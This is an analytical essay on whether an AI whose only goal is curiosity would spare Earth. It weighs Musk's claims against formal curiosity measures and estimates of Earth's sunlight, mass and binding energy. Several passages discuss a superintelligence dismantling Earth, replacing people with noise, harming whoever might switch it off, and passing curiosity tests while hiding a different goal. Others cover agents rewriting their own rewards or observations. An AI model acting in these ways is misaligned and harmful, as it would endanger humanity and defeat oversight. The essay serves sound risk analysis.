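# What a curiosity-maximizing superintelligence would give up by sparing Earth

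## The claim that a curious superintelligence would spare us, and the question of cost

A curiosity-maximizing superintelligence is a hypothetical AI whose only final goal is to learn or discover as much as possible. *Superintelligence* usually means an AI that outperforms people at practically every kind of thinking, from physics to persuasion. A *final goal* is what an agent wants for its own sake. A chess program's final goal is checkmate, and it tries to control the center of the board only because that helps it win.

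Nobody has built a curiosity-maximizing superintelligence. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has argued since 2023 that one would be safe to build, because a machine that wanted to understand the universe would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Critics answer that the atoms and sunlight that keep humanity going could support other things, some of which would interest the machine more.

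Critics answer that sparing Earth has an opportunity cost for a machine able to take the planet apart. *Sparing Earth* here means leaving the planet, its living people and the sunlight they need in place, with people free to go on with their lives. In economics, *opportunity cost* is the value of the best other use of a resource, which the owner gives up by keeping the resource in its present use.

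Suppose a woman owns an apartment by the sea and spends a dozen weekends a year there. The weekends feel free because she paid off the mortgage long ago. But a tenant would pay her $900 a month, and a friend has offered $500. Her weekends therefore cost her $900 a month, the best offer she turned down. The friend's lower offer doesn't change that cost. Knowing that weekends by the sea are better than leaving the place empty doesn't help her decide whether to rent it out.

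How much the $900 matters depends on what she already has. *Marginal value* is what one more unit of something adds, given what the owner already has. To a nurse with one apartment, $900 a month is a lot, but a landlord with four thousand apartments would hardly notice it and may well keep the sea view. A superintelligence with a solar system at its disposal is in a similar position to the landlord, and much of the case for sparing Earth rests on that similarity. But the landlord can forgo the rent because she also enjoys the sea, while the machine, by assumption, cares only about knowledge. It would spare Earth only if doing so yielded more knowledge than it gave up, however small that loss was.

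### What Musk has claimed since 2023

Musk made the claim on July 14, 2023, in a live audio talk on Twitter about his new company. He said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" because, to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He guessed that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined are less interesting than humanity.

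Musk did not claim to have proved that a curious superintelligence would spare us. Scott Alexander's reply three days later, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), quotes him calling the idea the best thing he could come up with for AI safety. Musk preferred making an AI curious to programming morality into it, because someone would then have to decide whose morality to use.

Musk has repeated the claim ever since with little change. In a video that circulated in early 2026, he called a maximally curious AI the safest AI, arguing that humans are more interesting than gas, dust and asteroids, according to The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity*. In July 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked him whether he would sell humanoid robots or use robots he controlled to produce goods and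 services. He answered, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), that it would be vanity to think he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself. He said that what matters most for safety is that the AI be maximally truth-seeking and curious, and that if it is, "I think it will foster humanity." When she reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, he said the risk was still not zero.

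Musk's most recent full restatement, the same in substance as in 2023, comes from his conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson on the podcast *The Builders*. *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類*, a Hong Kong report from HK01, dates the recording to August 6, 2026 and the broadcast to October 20. An edited Chinese translation from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅網), *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), has Musk saying that an AI with a desire to explore would naturally regard human civilization as a valuable specimen of evolution, and that a humanity spreading to many planets offers far more to study than a dead and barren universe. HK01 has him saying only that such an AI *may* prefer to see humanity keep developing. Neither gives his original English, so the stronger wording may be the translator's.

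According to Huxiu, in the same conversation he compared how humans would likely be treated to how people treat chimpanzees in a reserve. People mark out the boundary, leave the animals to breed, and watch from a distance.

By December Musk was also naming other aims. *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview", 2026), a translation by Huxiu (虎嗅网) of an interview with Tablet magazine, reports him suggesting that an AI could aim to maximize the total freedom of action of all humanity. A machine with that goal would have a reason to protect people whether or not they were interesting. This section examines the stronger claim that curiosity alone would lead a superintelligence to spare us.

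### The exchange with Dwarkesh Patel

In most of these statements, Musk only compares humanity with something dull. He went further in a long interview in February 2026 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe. Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, published the transcript.

Musk started from xAI's mission to understand the universe. He said that understanding requires curiosity and someone to do the understanding, so an AI with this mission would want more intelligence in the universe and want it to last longer. It follows, he said, that anyone curious about the universe will be curious about where humanity goes. Patel objected that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans looked like three separate aims. He said that humans try to understand the universe too, but they are not expanding the territory of chimpanzees.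 Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them.

Patel asked whether a reserve was then the best humans could hope for. Musk said he thought Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilization, and he would certainly impress this on it. He again added a second goal to support the first.

Patel then said that Soviet and Nazi physicists had been rigorous about physics, but that their rigor was no reason to want them to grow more powerful. He asked why an AI that is good at finding the truth should care about human consciousness. Musk conceded that he was talking about probabilities, then gave the usual argument from interest. He said that he loves Mars, but that it is "kind of boring" because it is a bunch of rocks, and that Earth is much more interesting. He argued that an AI true to its mission would want to see how humanity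 turns out.

Patel asked whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk replied, "But we're more interesting than rocks." Patel answered, "But we're not as interesting as the thing it could turn us into, right?" He said that something quite interesting but not human could happen on Earth, and asked why the AI would decide that humans are the most interesting thing to fill the galaxy.

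Musk said that most of what fills the galaxy will be robots, and Patel asked why the AI would not find those more interesting. Musk's reply is the nearest he has come to estimating what the AI would give up by sparing humanity. He said that an AI that wants to understand needs *scope*, meaning different types of thing, as well as scale. Eliminating humanity would, he said, add only "a very small number" of extra robots or solar cells, and the AI would lose the information associated with humanity and never see how humanity might evolve. He argued that it would make no sense to give that up for a minuscule increase in a population of identical robots.

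Patel partly accepted this. He suggested that the AI might keep humans on Earth and also make a million varieties of robot, which would get their own star systems. He then turned to whether humans would stay in charge. Musk said they would not, and neither man returned to what the AI would give up by sparing Earth.

### Rocks, robots and the best other use

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Musk's ideas on setting goals for AI "confused at best" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026). That seems too harsh on the question of what a superintelligence would give up by sparing us. Musk asked the right question, which is what the machine would gain by getting rid of people, but he answered it with the wrong comparison.

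Humanity is more interesting than Mars, which may be a good reason for a curious machine to use up Mars first. That would help the people on Earth, since the solar system holds a great deal of dull matter. But it doesn't settle what the machine should do with Earth once it has put that matter to use. Rocks are the machine's raw material, and nobody in this dispute expects it to clear away humanity to have more of them. The relevant comparison is between humanity and whatever else the machine could make from Earth.

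The identical robots are a somewhat better alternative to consider because the machine might at least build them, but they are still close to the worst thing it could build. A machine that wants to learn gets very little from one more copy of a robot it already understands. It would not use Earth's atoms that way, so the value of those copies doesn't show what the atoms are worth. The apartment's owner would make the same mistake if she calculated the cost of her weekends from the friend's $500.

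Humanity should be compared with the best other use of the same atoms and sunlight, judged by the machine's own standard of what counts as learning. Patel alludes to this comparison when he mentions the thing it could turn us into, and this is the critics' strongest point in the exchange. But he did not say what the thing was or how much anyone could learn from it, and an unnamed alternative can always sound more interesting than the people already here. Until somebody describes it and estimates its value at least roughly, Patel has only raised the possibility that humanity would lose the comparison.

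Musk's point about scope supports arguments both for and against sparing humanity. If new types of thing are worth more than extra copies, the machine has a reason to create types that have never existed, and humanity is only one of the possible types. But humanity is a type the machine already has, and it can make the million others elsewhere. This is the best version of Musk's case, and Patel's own suggestion about separate star systems comes close to granting it. The machine would then only have to decide what to do with Earth, a small part of the space available to it, rather than choose between humans and everything else it might make.

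Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, as Musk mentioned earlier in the same interview, but even that share could yield more knowledge than humans have to teach. Suppose the machine could make two billion libraries' worth of discoveries with the Sun's whole output, and each unit of energy yielded as much as the last. Earth's share would then yield one library. People would have to teach the machine more than that over the same period, beyond what it already knew about them. If returns diminish, so that the last units of energy yield much less than the first, Earth's share might yield only a pamphlet, and people would have to teach the machine less to exceed it. Musk's "very small number" is a count of robots and solar cells, but the comparison depends on how much knowledge they would produce.

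His other premise is that eliminating humanity would lose both the information it holds now and the chance to observe what it does next. But a machine might record much of the existing information beforehand. What people will do next century is harder to replace because it doesn't exist yet to be copied, and the case for an intact Earth probably depends more on this second loss.

A machine could also keep humanity without sparing Earth. Musk spoke of a choice between eliminating people and watching them prosper, but a machine would have many options in between. Astral Codex Ten points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies rarely fare well as a result. A machine that found humanity worth studying would have a reason to keep something to study. Whether it would also have a reason to leave eight billion people free on a whole planet depends on how much more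 it would learn that way.

Critics doubt that anyone could install curiosity as a goal. Astral Codex Ten argues that training by reward and punishment can produce a system that passes every test of curiosity while pursuing a different goal that coincided with curiosity during the tests. What follows assumes that somebody succeeded and that the machine wants only to understand the world.

Under that assumption, we first define what the machine counts as learning, since a different definition can reverse the answer. We then estimate how much matter, energy and time sparing Earth would take, and the value of their best other use. We compare that value numerically with the value of what the machine could learn from an intact Earth but not from any arrangement that uses fewer resources. Finally, we account for the machine's uncertainty about both values, given that it can postpone destroying Earth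 but can't undo it.

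## Deciding what the machine counts as learning

The word *curious* is too vague to determine what a machine would do with a planet, so someone has to define it as a quantity that the machine can measure and try to increase. Researchers have proposed several such quantities since about 1990, and four of them cover most of what people mean by the word: surprise, information gain, compression progress and novelty. In everyday cases the four give similar results, and a toddler exploring an unfamiliar kitchen would score well on all of them. They give different results when the learner is powerful enough to decide what there is to observe, as a superintelligence would be.

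To see the difference, suppose the machine has a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and thinks the two equally likely. It can flip the coin as often as it likes but can't turn it over to look.

### Surprise and the noisy television

The oldest proposal rewards the machine for whatever it fails to predict. If it gave an observation $o$ the probability $p(o)$, then on seeing $o$ it earns

$$r = -\log_2 p(o)$$

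bits of reward. An event that it was certain of earns nothing, and an event that it gave one chance in eight earns three bits.

Before the first flip, the machine gives heads a probability of three quarters, so heads would earn it 0.4 bits and tails 2 bits. If the coin lands tails, it must be fair, and the machine has nothing more to learn about it. Yet every further flip earns the machine another bit.

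A television showing random static does the same thing much faster, and researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) explains that better prediction doesn't solve it. Even an agent with a perfect model of its world receives an average reward equal to the *entropy* (average surprise) of what comes next, so it seeks out whatever is most random.

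Most of Burda and colleagues' findings support using surprise as a motive. They trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, and rewarded them only for errors in predicting a condensed version of the next image. With one way of condensing the image, the agents outscored a random player in three quarters of the Atari games, although they weren't trained on the score. An agent in Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. Agents also learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict. A surprise-seeking superintelligence would have a similar reason to keep humanity alive, but it would lose that reason once it could replace us with something less predictable.

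To test the television problem, the researchers put agents in a maze of nine rooms with a goal in the room farthest from the start. Agents that earned a reward only at the goal never found it. Agents that also earned a reward for surprise typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

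So the television did not always hold the agents permanently, whereas in the thought experiment it does. But these agents had a second reward, at the maze's goal, that could draw them away. A machine whose only final goal was surprise would have no second reward, so the maze probably understates its problem.

A machine that maximizes surprise would prefer static to people. A reader who knows English can often guess the next letter of a sentence, but a letter drawn at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits of information every time. As the machine came to understand us better, we would surprise it less, while static would remain as surprising as ever. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that if an AI's curiosity depended on a mathematical measure of complexity, it might rank humans above moon rocks but random noise above humans, and so replace people with noise. He calls the scenario exaggerated,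 but it follows quite directly from the goal of maximizing surprise.

How much of Earth the machine would use depends on how it adds up its surprise. If it counts every sensor it owns, each new sensor pointed at a new source of noise adds as much as the last, so it has a use for all the matter it can reach. If it counts only what arrives through one camera, a single screen of static already provides as much surprise as the camera can register. It would then need resources only to protect the screen and itself, which takes far less than a planet, though it could still harm anyone who might switch it off.

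The noise doesn't have to come from the physical world either. Burda and colleagues point out that a world with nothing random in it can still be unpredictable to a weak learner, or to one that sees only part of its surroundings. For example, a machine that guesses at digits of pi it hasn't yet calculated gets 3.3 bits of reward for each one, the same as for a roll of a ten-sided die.

### Information gain and Orseau's agents

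*Information gain* measures how much an observation changes the machine's beliefs about how the world works. Write $\theta$ for a hypothesis about the world, $p(\theta)$ for its probability before the observation and $p(\theta \mid o)$ for its probability afterwards. The gain is

$$\mathrm{IG}(o) = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid o)}{p(\theta)}.$$

The machine has to choose what to look at before it knows what it will see, so it averages this quantity over the possible observations. With $H$ for entropy, the average works out as

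$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}] = H(o) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(o \mid \theta)\big].$$

The first term is the surprise the machine expects. The second is the surprise that would remain if it knew which hypothesis was true. Subtracting the second from the first removes the noise.

For the first flip of the coin, the expected surprise is 0.81 bits. If the machine knew which coin it had, it would still expect one bit of surprise from the fair coin and none from the two-headed one, or 0.5 bits on average. The expected gain is the difference, 0.31 bits. A tail shows that the coin is fair, so the next flip has one bit of expected surprise, none of which more knowledge could remove. The expected gain is then zero, and the machine stops flipping. It would stop watching the television for the same reason, once it had established that the static was random.

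Laurent Orseau, a French computer scientist, made something like this the sole goal of an idealized agent. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, described an agent that needs no teacher and no outside reward, and that aims to explore its whole world in the best possible way. It has unlimited computing power. It begins by giving some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, then acts so as to rule out as many of them as it can. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, write its utility as

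$$u(h) = -\rho(h),$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the probability that the agent originally gave to all the worlds consistent with its history $h$. The more worlds it eliminates, the smaller $\rho(h)$ becomes and the better the agent does.

That works when nothing in the world happens by chance. An observation can then be improbable only because many of the possible worlds ruled it out, so seeking surprise is the same as seeking information. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes this equivalence for a close relative of Orseau's agent that uses the logarithm of the probability. The equivalence fails when some events happen by chance. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), by Leike and Marcus Hutter, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent from telling the possible worlds apart. Orseau said in a 2013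 interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that his own first design might stare at a detuned television forever.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) repairs the agent by making information gain its goal, and shows that the new agent doesn't count noise as information. The new agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes, so a machine of this kind might find out what would happen to a ruined Earth without ruining it. Orseau told Muehlhauser that he expected the agent not to dwell too long on any one source of information, but to explore elsewhere and perhaps come back.

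#### The emptied solar system

Alexander gives another example of curiosity gone wrong. Suppose training leaves an AI with the goal of knowing the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on the atoms that humans find interesting. It explores jungles and sends probes to Neptune's moons, and everyone admires its curiosity. Once it is powerful enough, it may want to destroy the solar system, because it can be completely confident that it knows every fact about an empty one.

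This machine values being fully informed, which is different from valuing learning. A student can raise the share of a library she has read by reading more books or by burning the ones she hasn't read. Measured by information gain, only the reading counts. Once the machine has decided to empty the solar system, it can foresee the result, so it learns nothing from observing the emptiness.

Ring and Orseau studied a machine closely related to Alexander's. They imagined giving several idealized agents a *delusion box*, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that earned a point for each correct prediction would program the box to produce an easily predictable sequence, blocking out the real world. An agent that sought rewards would set its own reward to the maximum. Of the agents they compared, only the knowledge-seeker had no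 lasting use for the box, because it can't learn anything from a message it wrote itself. They offer these results mostly as arguments rather than formal theorems.

Orseau told Muehlhauser, more generally, that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, since it already knows whatever it would plant in the world. This is convincing for an agent with unlimited computing power, but less so for a machine that somebody could build. Such a machine can start a simulation without knowing how it will end, and so learn something from the result. It might also erase its memory and learn everything again, unless its designers had defined the goal to give no credit for relearning.

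#### What information gain implies for Earth

A machine that seeks information gain can collect only a limited amount. The coin can never yield more than one bit in total, because the machine began with one bit of uncertainty. The same holds for a whole world. *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's online demonstration of agents like Orseau's, gives the standard way of assigning the starting probabilities. A world whose shortest description is a program of $K$ bits gets probability $2^{-K}$. If the machine became certain that it lived in that world, it would have gained all the information available, which is $\log_2(1/2^{-K})$, or $K$ bits.

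The size of $K$ depends on what the hypotheses describe. If they describe only the laws of nature, $K$ may be quite small, and the machine could come close to finishing. People would then matter to it only for what they revealed about those laws, and a laboratory might reveal nearly all of that too. If the hypotheses also describe where everything is and what has happened to it, $K$ is enormous. The lives of eight billion people then count, and so does the shape of every pebble on Mars, with a bit about a pebble counting exactly as much as a bit about a person. The formula itself doesn't support Musk's belief that humanity is more interesting than rocks. He would have to show that people offer more to learn for the same resources, or add a preference for people to the formula.

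A goal that the machine can nearly complete is also less reassuring than it sounds. After ten heads in a row, the machine is almost sure that it has the two-headed coin, with about a hundredth of a bit still to learn. A machine with no other final goal would keep flipping where a person would stop, and it would have a reason to use the planet for equipment if doing so brought it slightly closer to certainty.

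Orseau's ideal agent has unlimited computing power, so it learns nothing from a proof or from a simulation whose program it knows, only from observing the actual world. Any real machine would also be uncertain about theorems, and its designers would have to decide whether to count them among its hypotheses. If they do, the machine can go on learning long after it has understood the physical world. Otherwise, it has to get all its knowledge from existing matter and energy, including Earth's.

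The designers would also have to decide whether the hypotheses cover things that don't exist yet. Alexander imagines an AI that is curious only about existing objects. It might forbid people to have children, since it wouldn't be curious about what those children would do and they would only complicate the picture. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's agent would be curious about nonexistent objects too, because it cares about the consequences of actions that nobody has taken. For the same reason, it would be curious about whatever else it could make from the matter that people use.

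### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, measures learning by how much shorter a machine can make the description of everything it has observed. Let $C(p, h)$ be the number of bits that a compression program $p$ needs to store the history $h$. When the machine improves its program, it earns

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h).$$

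Suppose the two-headed coin has landed heads a thousand times and the machine has stored each flip as one bit. When it notices the pattern, it replaces the record with "heads, 1,000 times", which takes perhaps 20 bits, so it earns about 980. A thousand flips of a fair coin take about a thousand bits however long the machine thinks about them, so it earns nothing.

The machine gets no reward from static, which no program can compress, or from a blank wall, whose description is already short. The reward comes from discovering patterns that it doesn't yet know but is able to learn, which is fairly close to what people mean by "interesting."

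Schmidhuber came to this idea through the television problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that he first proposed using prediction errors as the reward, but the trouble with random environments soon became apparent. In 1991 he suggested rewarding reductions in error over time. Random static keeps the error high, so there is no improvement to reward.

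#### Curiosity rewards in 2025

Thirty-four years later, researchers were still working out how to do this with little computation. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) trained one network to predict what an agent would see next and a second to estimate how wrong the first had been before its latest update. The agent's reward is that estimate minus the current error, so the reward is larger where predictions are improving. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and that otherwise the gain is at most a constant multiple of the reward. Their method therefore rewards improvement in prediction, as Schmidhuber's did, and also approximates the information gain that Orseau's later agent maximizes.

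The first comparison used pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a picture of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. With the new method, the reward for both sequences fell to zero after about 150 steps. A 2022 method that estimates the noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps, and gave the random digits more reward until then. A method that rewards novelty gave the random digits more reward throughout.

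In a second test, the agent drove a simulated car and had an extra control that replaced its view with random numbers. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. With the noise available, the new method's coverage fell from 77 to 67 percent, while that of a method Burda and colleagues had also used fell from 91 to 13 percent. Without the noise, four of the six older methods visited more cells than the new one, so whatever helps it resist distraction may also make it explore less.

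Success in these small worlds is weak evidence about a superintelligence, but the results do show that only some formulas for curiosity produce a fascination with noise, and that engineers can design around it. A critic who relies on the television example alone to argue that a curious machine would discard humanity is attacking a version of curiosity that a competent designer would avoid.

#### What compression progress implies for Earth

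Earth does well by this measure at first. Languages, genomes and markets are neither pure noise nor completely uniform, and they are full of patterns that nobody has fully worked out. The machine would have a reason to keep watching them while its descriptions of them were still getting shorter. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, Schmidhuber wrote that he expects life to fascinate some AIs only "as long as they don't fully understand it".

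Compression progress, unlike information gain, grows with the amount of data a discovery compresses. If the two-headed coin had landed heads a million times before the machine noticed the pattern, the discovery would have counted as nearly a million bits of progress instead of 980, while the information gain would still have been one bit at most. A machine that maximized compression progress might therefore collect huge archives before studying them, and it would need matter and energy for sensors and storage. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity can be satisfied better by something very boring than by anything we would find interesting. For compression progress, that could plausibly be a warehouse of records that all hide one simple pattern.

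The machine can also produce its own material to learn from. In the Scientific American essay, Schmidhuber describes artificial curiosity as continually inventing and solving new problems, and he compares this to children at play. His formula doesn't require the history $h$ to come from the natural world, so it can include simulation output or a table of prime numbers. If the machine counts learning from such data, it has no obvious point at which to stop, and people would have to compete with every learnable pattern it could generate.

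### Novelty, and Musk's scope and scale

Novelty is the simplest of the four to state. Let $M$ be the set of everything the machine has already encountered and $d$ a measure of how different two things are. A new state $s$ earns

$$r = \min_{s' \in M} d(s, s'),$$

which is its distance from the most similar thing in memory. Burda and colleagues describe the same idea in *novelty search*, a branch of evolutionary computing that looks for unfamiliar solutions instead of successful ones.

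If a thousand coin flips count as one state, the difference between two states can be measured by the number of flips on which they differ. A fair coin will almost certainly produce a sequence nobody has seen, which differs from any particular earlier sequence in about 500 places. A two-headed coin produces the same sequence every time, so only the first run is new. A novelty-seeking machine would therefore flip a fair coin forever. It would also get stuck watching television static, unless its measure of difference treated all static as alike.

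Whoever chooses the measure $d$ largely decides how much humanity is worth to the machine before it observes anything. If $d$ compares chemical composition, eight billion people count as nearly identical. If it compares life stories, each person counts as new, but a measure fine enough to distinguish people by their biographies may also count each snowflake as new because its branches differ.

Musk's remark about scope and scale is closest to this definition. But it differs from the formula above, which rewards the machine only for meeting something for the first time. The machine has already had its reward for today's Earth and would lose none of it by destroying the planet. It would still be rewarded when people did things they had never done before, but a destroyed Earth would also be a state it had never seen.

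Scope more naturally means the variety that exists at one time. If the machine values the number of different types in existence, it loses something when the last member of a type disappears. That gives it a reason to preserve only a small number of humans, because a village would keep the type in existence as well as a planet full of people does.

Scale has the opposite effect, since it rewards having more of everything without limit. Musk has not said how much scale he would trade for a given amount of scope, and a machine would need to know. He often applies the phrase "scope and scale" to consciousness in particular, which helps because static and snowflakes would no longer count. The machine would have to fill its collection with minds. Human minds would count, but nothing in the phrase favors them over minds that the machine designed itself and could run on less energy.

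### The four definitions side by side

Of the four definitions, information gain and compression progress best fit Musk's aim of understanding the universe, because a machine can score well on surprise or novelty without understanding anything. Under both, Earth's value lies in what the machine has yet to learn from it, so the case for sparing Earth weakens as the machine learns. The two differ most on whether the learning ever ends, and much of that difference comes from choices the designers would have to make about mathematics and simulated worlds.

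| Definition | Can the machine complete the goal? | Does it count mathematics and simulated worlds? | Does it reward making new things to study? | What it implies for Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | No, because noise never stops being surprising. A fixed set of sensors limits how fast the reward can come in. | Yes, wherever the machine can't work out the result in advance. | Yes, but sources of noise are the cheapest things to make. | Static is a better use of the same matter than people are. |
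| Information gain | Nearly. The total can't exceed what the machine didn't know at the start, but the last fraction of a bit still counts. | Only if the designers include them among the hypotheses. | Yes, if the hypotheses cover things that nobody has built yet. | Earth is worth what it can still reveal, and facts about people get no extra weight. |
| Compression progress | No, if the machine can generate its own data. Otherwise only when it runs out of patterns to find. | Yes, if the machine's history includes its own computations. | Yes. Schmidhuber's curious machines invent their own problems. | Earth is worth watching until the machine stops finding shorter descriptions of it. |
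| Novelty or diversity | No, as long as new states or types remain possible. | Only if the measure of difference applies to them. | Yes. Making new things is the most direct way to earn the reward. | Novelty gives a reason to change Earth. Diversity gives a reason to keep at least a few people. |

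## Counting the matter, energy and time that sparing Earth takes

The machine needs energy, matter and time to learn, whichever definition of learning its designers choose, and sparing Earth ties up some of each. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light but makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so whether it is "a tiny fraction" of what the machine could use depends on which resource the machine is short of.

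### Sunlight and food

Earth blocks as much sunlight as a flat disk of the same radius. The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) gives an equatorial radius of 6.378 million meters, sunlight of 1,361 watts per square meter at Earth's distance, and a total solar output of $3.828 \times 10^{26}$ watts. The power that falls on Earth is therefore

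$$\pi \times (6.378 \times 10^{6})^2 \times 1361 \approx 1.74 \times 10^{17}\ \text{watts},$$

and its share of the Sun's output is

$$\frac{1.74 \times 10^{17}}{3.828 \times 10^{26}} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10},$$

or one part in 2.2 billion.

This share matters to a machine that has built a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and together catch most of its light. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* uses the same figure for the sunlight the machine would lose by leaving a hole in the collectors for Earth, and compares it to $77 out of a billionaire's fortune.

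People's bodies need far less energy than the planet receives. Yudkowsky puts a human body's power use at 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts. That is 1/217,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output.

But people have to get the 800 gigawatts as food. If crops store roughly one percent of the light they receive, feeding everyone takes about 80 terawatts of light, which is still less than a two-thousandth of what falls on Earth. Nearly all the rest warms the planet or sustains other living things.

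### Earth's share of the matter

The International Astronomical Union also gives the strength of Earth's gravity and the Sun's in a form that makes their masses easy to compare:

$$\frac{3.986 \times 10^{14}}{1.327 \times 10^{20}} \approx 3.0 \times 10^{-6}.$$

NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun* has the same ratio the other way up, with the Sun weighing as much as 333,000 Earths.

A table from the University of Rochester lists Earth's mass as 5.97 trillion trillion kilograms. In the same units, Mercury, Venus and Mars total 5.84, and the four giant planets total about 2,657. Earth therefore makes up about half the mass of the rocky planets and about 0.2 percent of the mass of all eight planets. Including moons and asteroids would change these shares very little.

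| What the machine is short of | Earth's share | Project for which this share matters |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's light | $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | Running as much equipment as possible on sunlight, with a Dyson swarm already built |
| The Sun's matter | $3.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | Taking the Sun apart for fuel or raw material |
| Planetary matter of any kind | 0.2% | Using everything in the planets, including the giants' hydrogen and helium |
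| Matter from the four rocky planets | 50% | Building solid equipment, such as computers, sensors and archives, without mining the giant planets or the Sun |
| Whatever it can reach at the start | Nearly 100% | Growing quickly enough to get off Earth |

Musk's figure of half a billionth is correct for Earth's share of sunlight, but people often mistakenly use it for what a machine short of matter or time would give up by sparing Earth. For a machine that builds only with matter from the four rocky planets, Earth is half of the total supply, a fraction about a billion times larger.

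A machine that wanted only sunlight could get it without touching Earth's matter. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that half of Mercury would provide enough material for the reflectors of a Dyson swarm, a large group of satellites that collect the Sun's light. Spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, that material would come to 3.9 kilograms per square meter, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimeter thick, and Armstrong and Sandberg expect a far thinner film to work. The machine would need Earth's matter only if it wanted more equipment than it could make from the other rocky planets, as it might if it collected huge archives.

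The giant planets also contain many Earth masses of rock and metal, buried under deep layers of lighter material. The Sun contains far more. NASA lists it as 72 percent hydrogen and 25 percent helium, and the remaining 3 percent or so amounts to about 10,000 Earth masses of heavier elements. If the machine could extract this material, Earth's share of the available heavier elements would be only about one part in 10,000.

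### The energy needed to take Earth apart

Gravity holds a planet together, and the energy needed to pull all its matter apart is called its *gravitational binding energy*. For a ball of mass $M$ and radius $R$ with the same density throughout, it is

$$U = \frac{3GM^2}{5R},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant. Earth's mass and radius give $2.24 \times 10^{32}$ joules. The real planet is denser toward the center, which raises the figure to about $2.5 \times 10^{32}$.

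In about a week (650,000 seconds), the Sun emits as much energy as it would take to dismantle Earth. The sunlight that falls on Earth would take 45 million years to supply that much. So a machine that had only Earth's sunlight couldn't realistically dismantle the planet, while one with a Dyson swarm could do it quickly.

The one-week estimate assumes that no energy is wasted. For taking Mercury apart, Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the energy they catch and that a tenth of that goes into lifting material. At that efficiency, taking Earth apart would use the Sun's whole output for about seven and a half months.

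By sparing Earth, the machine saves the energy needed to dismantle it, and this saving should be subtracted from the value of the matter it gives up. A machine that needed only more power would have no reason to dismantle Earth, because it could catch Earth's sunlight closer to the Sun and leave the planet intact but dark.

Even a machine that wanted rock and metal would probably start elsewhere. Armstrong and Sandberg put Mercury's binding energy at $1.8 \times 10^{30}$ joules, or 5.5 million joules per kilogram. Earth's is 42 million joules per kilogram, the highest of the four rocky planets, so the machine would take Earth last of them if energy per kilogram were all that mattered.

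Metal is much harder to extract from the Sun. The same formula gives the Sun a binding energy equal to about 19 million years of its output. Heat already inside the Sun would supply part of that energy, but the machine would still need to burn hydrogen much faster than the Sun does to get the metal soon.

### Why the price is highest at the start

A new superintelligence would presumably begin on Earth's surface with little or no equipment elsewhere, so the sunlight reaching Earth would be almost all the sunlight it could use. If it left all of that sunlight to people, it would give up nearly all the solar energy available to it, rather than half a billionth.

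The same change of scale applies to burning living things for fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares recalls that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he cautions that he hasn't checked the figure for years. If it is right, burning all life on Earth would give the machine about as much energy as ten days of the planet's sunlight. Once it has a Dyson swarm, it can collect that much in less than half a millisecond.

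Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to dismantle Mercury gives a rough idea of how soon a superintelligence could leave Earth. The plan starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury, which at their assumed efficiency produces about three gigawatts, the output of a few large power stations. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next. They allow five years to turn rock into working collectors, and Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. Because the growth is exponential, they don't think the details matter much.

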